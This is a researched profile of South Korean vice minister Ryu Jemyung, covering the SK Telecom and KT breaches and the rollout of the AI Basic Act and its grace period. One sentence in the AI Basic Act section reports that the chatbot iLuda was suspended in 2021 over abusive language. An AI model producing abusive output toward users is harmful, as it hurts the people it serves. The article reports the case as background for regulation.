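The attackers first got into SK Telecom's systems on 6 August 2021, through a server on a management network connected to the internet. Login details stored there in plain text let them into the server that holds subscriber data and checks each SIM. Much of the malware was BPFDoor, which gives outsiders hidden access to a server. Unlike KT and LG Uplus, SK Telecom did not encrypt the secret keys that prove a SIM is genuine.

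The company had a chance to catch the attack early when a server restarted abnormally on 23 February 2022. Staff investigated without telling the authorities and checked only one of six logs. Ryu said the other five could have shown them that the subscriber server was already infected.

Under SK Telecom's terms of service, customers owed no cancellation fee if the company was at fault. Ryu announced that SK Telecom was at fault because it had broken the law and failed to take proper care of SIM data. Four of the five law firms the ministry consulted agreed, and the fifth wanted more information, Asia Economy reported. Ryu said that if SK Telecom refused to waive the fees, the ministry could order it to do so and might cancel its registration as an operator.

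SK Telecom agreed the same day. It waived the fees for customers who left between 19 April and 14 July, announced a compensation and security programme worth 1 trillion won, and lowered its sales forecast for the year from 17.8 trillion to 17 trillion won. The ministry planned to fine the company for reporting late. It also planned to refer the company for criminal investigation for violating the order to preserve data, according to MLex's *South Korea holds SK Telecom liable for massive USIM data leak* (2025).

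The decision was well founded, but it came late for customers. Those who had already left got their money back, but customers who had stayed because of the fee had ten days to change their minds. Yoo's argument for waiting has some merit, because the plain-text passwords and neglected logs made the case against the company much stronger. Ryu also limited the decision to this incident and said the answer might differ in another. That was legally cautious, but it meant customers in a future breach might face the same wait.

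The Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, ran its own investigation and fined SK Telecom 134.8 billion won in August 2025. SK Telecom challenged the fine in court in 2026, according to a news report in an exhibit published by the US trade representative's office. The two investigations seem to differ on what the company knew in 2022. The ministry criticised it for not reporting signs of malware that year. But in July 2026 a commission official said SK Telecom had not knowingly hidden an infection in 2022, and that the earlier intrusion had come to light only during the 2025 investigation (안, 2026, *'개인정보 유출' SKT 1348억, KT 540억⋯"매출 산정·유출 규모 달라*).

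The breach did not do SK Telecom lasting commercial damage. The share of customers leaving each month rose after the attack but returned to its earlier level of about 0.8 percent within a year, according to *벼랑 끝에서 다시 정상으로"···SKT, 1년 만에 '고객만족도 1위' 탈환한 비결* (김, 2026).

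## Second Vice Minister since June 2025

President Lee appointed Ryu on 29 June 2025, while the SK Telecom investigation was still under way. Asia Economy reported that the president's spokesperson, Kang Yoo-jung, called him the right person to work on AI policy with Bae Kyung-hoon, the nominee for minister, and Ha Jung-woo, the president's AI secretary.

### Bae, Ha and the division of work

Bae and Ha both came from industry. Bae had become president of LG AI Research in 2021, according to *CV Kyunghoon BAE Minister of Science and ICT Korea* (BMBWF, 2026), on the Austrian science ministry's website. Ha had worked at Naver. Ryu was the only career official of the three, and Kang expected him to lead on issues involving several ministries and to help make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

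The minister, Bae, is responsible for the whole of MSIT and answers for it in the National Assembly. The First Vice Minister handles science and research, and the Second Vice Minister handles ICT and AI. The AI policy office and the Office of Network Policy, Ryu's previous post, both report to the Second Vice Minister. Ryu therefore oversees the drafting of AI rules, the funding of AI programmes and the response to breaches at telecoms companies. Bae, who by October 2025 was also a deputy prime minister, usually makes the larger announcements.

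In his inaugural address on 30 June, Ryu said South Korea needed "sovereign" AI, meaning it should not depend on foreign technology companies for core technologies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Vice Minister Ryu Jemyung Stresses "National AI Self-Reliance"*. He promised more GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and support for Korean-designed chips made only for AI. Asia Business Daily's *Vice Minister Ryu Jemyung of Science and ICT* reported that he also wanted to "rationalise" regulation.

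The team around him changed in 2026. Lee Hae-min took over as the president's AI secretary on 1 September, according to *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재* (박, 2026). Ha became the full-time vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body that coordinates AI policy across the government.

### What the AI Basic Act requires

Ryu's largest regulatory task in his new post was the AI Basic Act, which he inherited. According to the OECD, lawmakers introduced the first bill in July 2020, merged 19 bills into one and passed it on 26 December 2024. Ryu was then running the Office of Network Policy. The Act regulates AI and supports the AI industry with measures for data, computing and small companies.

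Generative AI had already caused public harm in South Korea. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes the chatbot iLuda, which was suspended in 2021 over its abusive language, and a 2024 scandal over AI-generated sexual images, mostly of underage girls.

The Act places duties on companies that provide AI or use someone else's AI in their own products. The duties depend on the type of system:

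| Type | Systems covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI | Systems that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights, in areas the Act lists | Manage risks, explain results, protect users and publish a contact for the person in charge |
| Generative AI | Systems that produce text, images, sound or video | Tell users in advance that the service uses AI and label what it produces |
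| High-performance AI | Systems trained with at least 10^26 calculations | Identify and reduce risks, and monitor and respond to safety incidents |

The high-impact category is the hardest to apply. The Act lists ten areas: energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric data in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, public services, and the assessment of schoolchildren. Classification depends on how a company uses the AI, so a car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI falls under hiring.

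To count as high-impact, a system in one of these areas must also pose a serious enough risk. *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (이, 2026), a lawyer's column, compares a hiring tool that corrects spelling in applications with one that scores and ranks applicants. The second is much more likely to count as high-impact, even if a manager approves the result, because the manager may simply accept the ranking.

Companies have to assess for themselves whether a system is high-impact before they offer it. If they can't decide, they can ask the ministry to confirm. Operators of high-impact systems also have to "make efforts" to assess the effects on basic rights, a weaker duty than having to carry out an assessment.

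The law requires a clearer notice or label when AI-generated sound, images or video could pass for real. Companies don't have to notify users if the use of AI is obvious or if they use it only for internal work, according to *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026). The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, notes that the law also provides for companies to designate a local representative, which matters mainly to foreign firms.

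The maximum fine is 30 million won. The privacy regulator's fine against SK Telecom was about 4,500 times as large. For a big company, an order to correct a violation and the publicity around it would probably matter more than the fine.

### The decree and the grace period

The Act left many details to an enforcement decree and guidelines, which the ministry had originally planned to prepare by June 2025. On 8 August, at a seminar in the National Assembly, Ryu told reporters that this work was "almost complete" and that the ministry would soon publish the rules for comment. According to Asia Business Daily's *Jemyung Ryu, Vice Minister of Science and ICT*, he said in his speech that the Act and its rules would support industry and investment and "build a foundation for the trustworthy use of AI by the public".

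Sunmin Park, an executive director at Google Korea, said at the same seminar that rules published in August would leave companies only four months to prepare, while cloud companies thought they needed at least a year.

The ministry took the draft to the National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September. More than 80 outside experts had worked on it, and the ministry had held 74 meetings to gather opinions. An official promised "only the minimum necessary regulations". If a company already met a similar duty under another law, the ministry would treat it as complying with the AI Basic Act too. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*, the draft also included a period of guidance before any fines, but the ministry had not decided its length.

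Bae, rather than Ryu, first indicated how long the grace period might be, telling lawmakers on 29 October that the ministry was considering more than a year for fines. He was also considering a grace period for the ministry's power to investigate companies, which worried start-ups. Hwang Jung-a of the Democratic Party had asked for about three years for both, according to Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*.

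The formal comment period ran from 12 November to 22 December. MSIT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* announced that fines would have a grace period of at least one year and that the ministry would help companies comply. The government later said the grace period for investigations would also be at least one year. The Act and the decree came into force on 22 January 2026.

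The schedule supported Google's concern. The law took effect ten weeks after the comment period opened and only a month after it closed. The grace period made up for some of this, since companies would generally not be penalized for mistakes in the first year. But the duties themselves, including the duty to check whether a system is high-impact, have applied since January.

The ministry was responsible for the delay, and there is no record of how much of it was due to Ryu. In August he said the rules were nearly ready, which was probably true of the draft that reached the committee a month later. But the formal comment period, which was the step companies needed, took three months to begin.

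### Complaints from both sides

By late 2026, critics were attacking the law both for burdening companies and for failing to protect people. Some of these complaints concerned the same problem, how the law treats AI that a company uses internally.

The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, asked for 19 changes in October. It objected that AI used only inside a company faced the same rules as AI offered to customers, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026). Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, by contrast, warned that a bank that builds its own AI to assess loans could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and therefore has no duties under the Act. Applicants might then never learn that AI had assessed them, and would have little basis for challenging a refusal.

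Kang said only that the Act's wording leaves room to argue that such a bank is exempt. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported that she wanted the law to state more clearly which companies and uses it covers. That seems better than exempting internal AI altogether. An AI that summarises a company's own documents and one that decides who gets a loan are both internal, but only the second directly affects people outside the company.

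In August 2026 Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine other lawmakers proposed amending the Act to let the state designate and manage AI models that could threaten national security or public safety. They argued that the Act had only general rules on high-impact AI and no adequate system for dealing with high-risk models and cyber threats. Theirs was one of nine amendment bills introduced between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Another would require companies to set limits in advance on what AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, may do. A third would add the management of workers to the areas the Act treats as high-impact.

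Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, pointed to the lack of rules on compensation. When an AI agent takes many steps in a short time, it can be hard to establish which step caused harm and whether the developer or the operator is responsible. But Jeong wanted the government to assess the economic and social effects of new rules before adopting them.

The ministry has mainly responded by keeping regulation to a minimum, delaying the fines and offering advice. This eases part of the burden on companies, but it does little for people harmed by AI, and companies still have to work out whether the law applies to them.

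The ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries by September 2026, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact AI, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). One problem was invisible watermarks, which software can detect but people can't see. The guidelines allow them, but a company that uses one must also tell people at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content, which removes much of the reason for choosing an invisible mark.

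### Enforcement in late 2026

The grace period was still running in early December 2026 and, because it lasts at least a year, cannot end before 22 January 2027. Until it ends, the law depends mostly on companies classifying their own systems honestly and following the rules with little threat of a penalty. The queries to the support desk show that companies are paying attention, but not how many comply.

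Amendments to the law had already taken effect on 21 July 2026, promoting the use of AI by public bodies. They also added job seekers, farmers, women returning to work and others to the groups entitled to help with AI, Asia Economy reported.

On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee decided that the government should generally amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. Defence and national security, which the Act does not cover, would get separate legislation (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Ten days later ZDNet Korea reported that the government intended to revise the Act to support innovation by companies.

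### The KT breach

Ryu also continued to deal with telecoms security. In September 2025 some KT customers found charges on their phone bills for purchases they had not made. Attackers had used illegal femtocells, small base stations that connect to a carrier's network, to intercept customers' data and approve the payments. On 10 September, Ryu briefed reporters on the case.

The ministry published its final findings on 29 December. It counted 368 victims, who had lost 243 million won, and found that the attackers had obtained the identifying data of 22,227 customers. It also concluded that KT was at fault and that all its customers could leave without a cancellation fee. The privacy regulator later fined KT 54 billion won, according to 안's article on the SK Telecom and KT fines.

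The ministry reached the same conclusion on fees as it had for SK Telecom, but customers waited longer for the decision, which came nearly four months after Ryu's briefing. As before, the ministry first needed evidence that the company was at fault.

### Universities and start-ups

Much of Ryu's other recorded work has been promoting AI, often at public events. On 24 July 2025 he met professors and company representatives to discuss the shortage of AI specialists. They met at VAIV Company, an AI firm where graduate students from Korean universities were doing joint research. Ryu called talent "a key task for national AI competitiveness" and promised practical support, according to Financial News' *Ryu Jemyung, Second Vice Minister of Ministry of Science and ICT, Discusses* (2025).

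A larger programme followed in 2026. The ministry chose 18 "AI-centred universities", which are to teach all their students the basics of AI, and 15 graduate schools that train people to apply AI in industry. Of these 33, 19 are outside the Seoul region. At their joint launch on 29 September, Ryu said the ministry would turn the existing software-centred universities into AI-centred ones in 2027. *류제명 차관 "내년 SW중심대학 AI중심대학 전면 전환* (방, 2026) reports that he was giving the speech on Bae's behalf, so it is better evidence of ministry policy than of his own views. The programme was too new to have results.

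Ryu described his early career to young founders of AI start-ups on 13 August 2026. He said he had joined the Ministry of Information and Communication 30 years earlier, which supports 1996 as the year he entered the civil service. After a first post in legal affairs, he had moved to the software promotion division. One of his first tasks there was a programme to support new companies in the late 1990s, when Naver was starting out.

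Ryu admitted that conditions for founders in South Korea were still worse than in Silicon Valley or China, but said the founders of the 1990s had managed with less. According to *류제명 차관 "30년전 네이버처럼...AI 시대 유니콘 탄생 기대* (박, 2026), 268 companies had applied to a ministry contest for AI start-ups, more than 33 for each place. The ministry proposed holding another in the first half of 2027.

### The global AI hub and statements on risk

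On 23 July 2026, Ryu led South Korea's delegation to a meeting in Chengdu, China, of digital and AI ministers from APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies. He described AI as a "production revolution" and presented the government's plans for chips, data centres and "physical AI" (AI in robots, vehicles and other machines). *류제명 차관, APEC 디지털·AI 장관회의서 '포용적 AX' 비전 제시* (박, 2026) reported that the ministers adopted a joint declaration on cooperation.

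In Chengdu he also introduced the idea of a "global AI hub", and on 7 October he presented it to 24 ambassadors in Seoul. Through the hub, UN agencies and development banks would work with companies and researchers on problems such as climate change, health, food and refugees. They would share data and models, test solutions and help set international AI rules. The government was planning an office in South Korea, according to 홍. The proposal fits Ryu's experience at the OECD and the World Bank, but there is no record that he originated it. He had not said which organisations would pay for it or what powers it would have.

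In the same speech, Ryu made his clearest recorded statement on AI risk. He said South Korea believed that the world should share the benefits of AI and that countries should solve "the risks and challenges" together. He did not say which risks, and his August 2025 remark about trustworthy AI was just as general.

Ryu has made few public statements on AI safety, and they are much less substantial than his statements on chips, talent and industry. For example, he has no statement on record about the Act's safety duties for high-performance AI, or about what the government should do if a model proved dangerous. He may still have worked on the subject inside the ministry, where officials do most of their work out of public view.

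It is unconfirmed whether Ryu was still Second Vice Minister in December 2026, two months after he spoke to the ambassadors.
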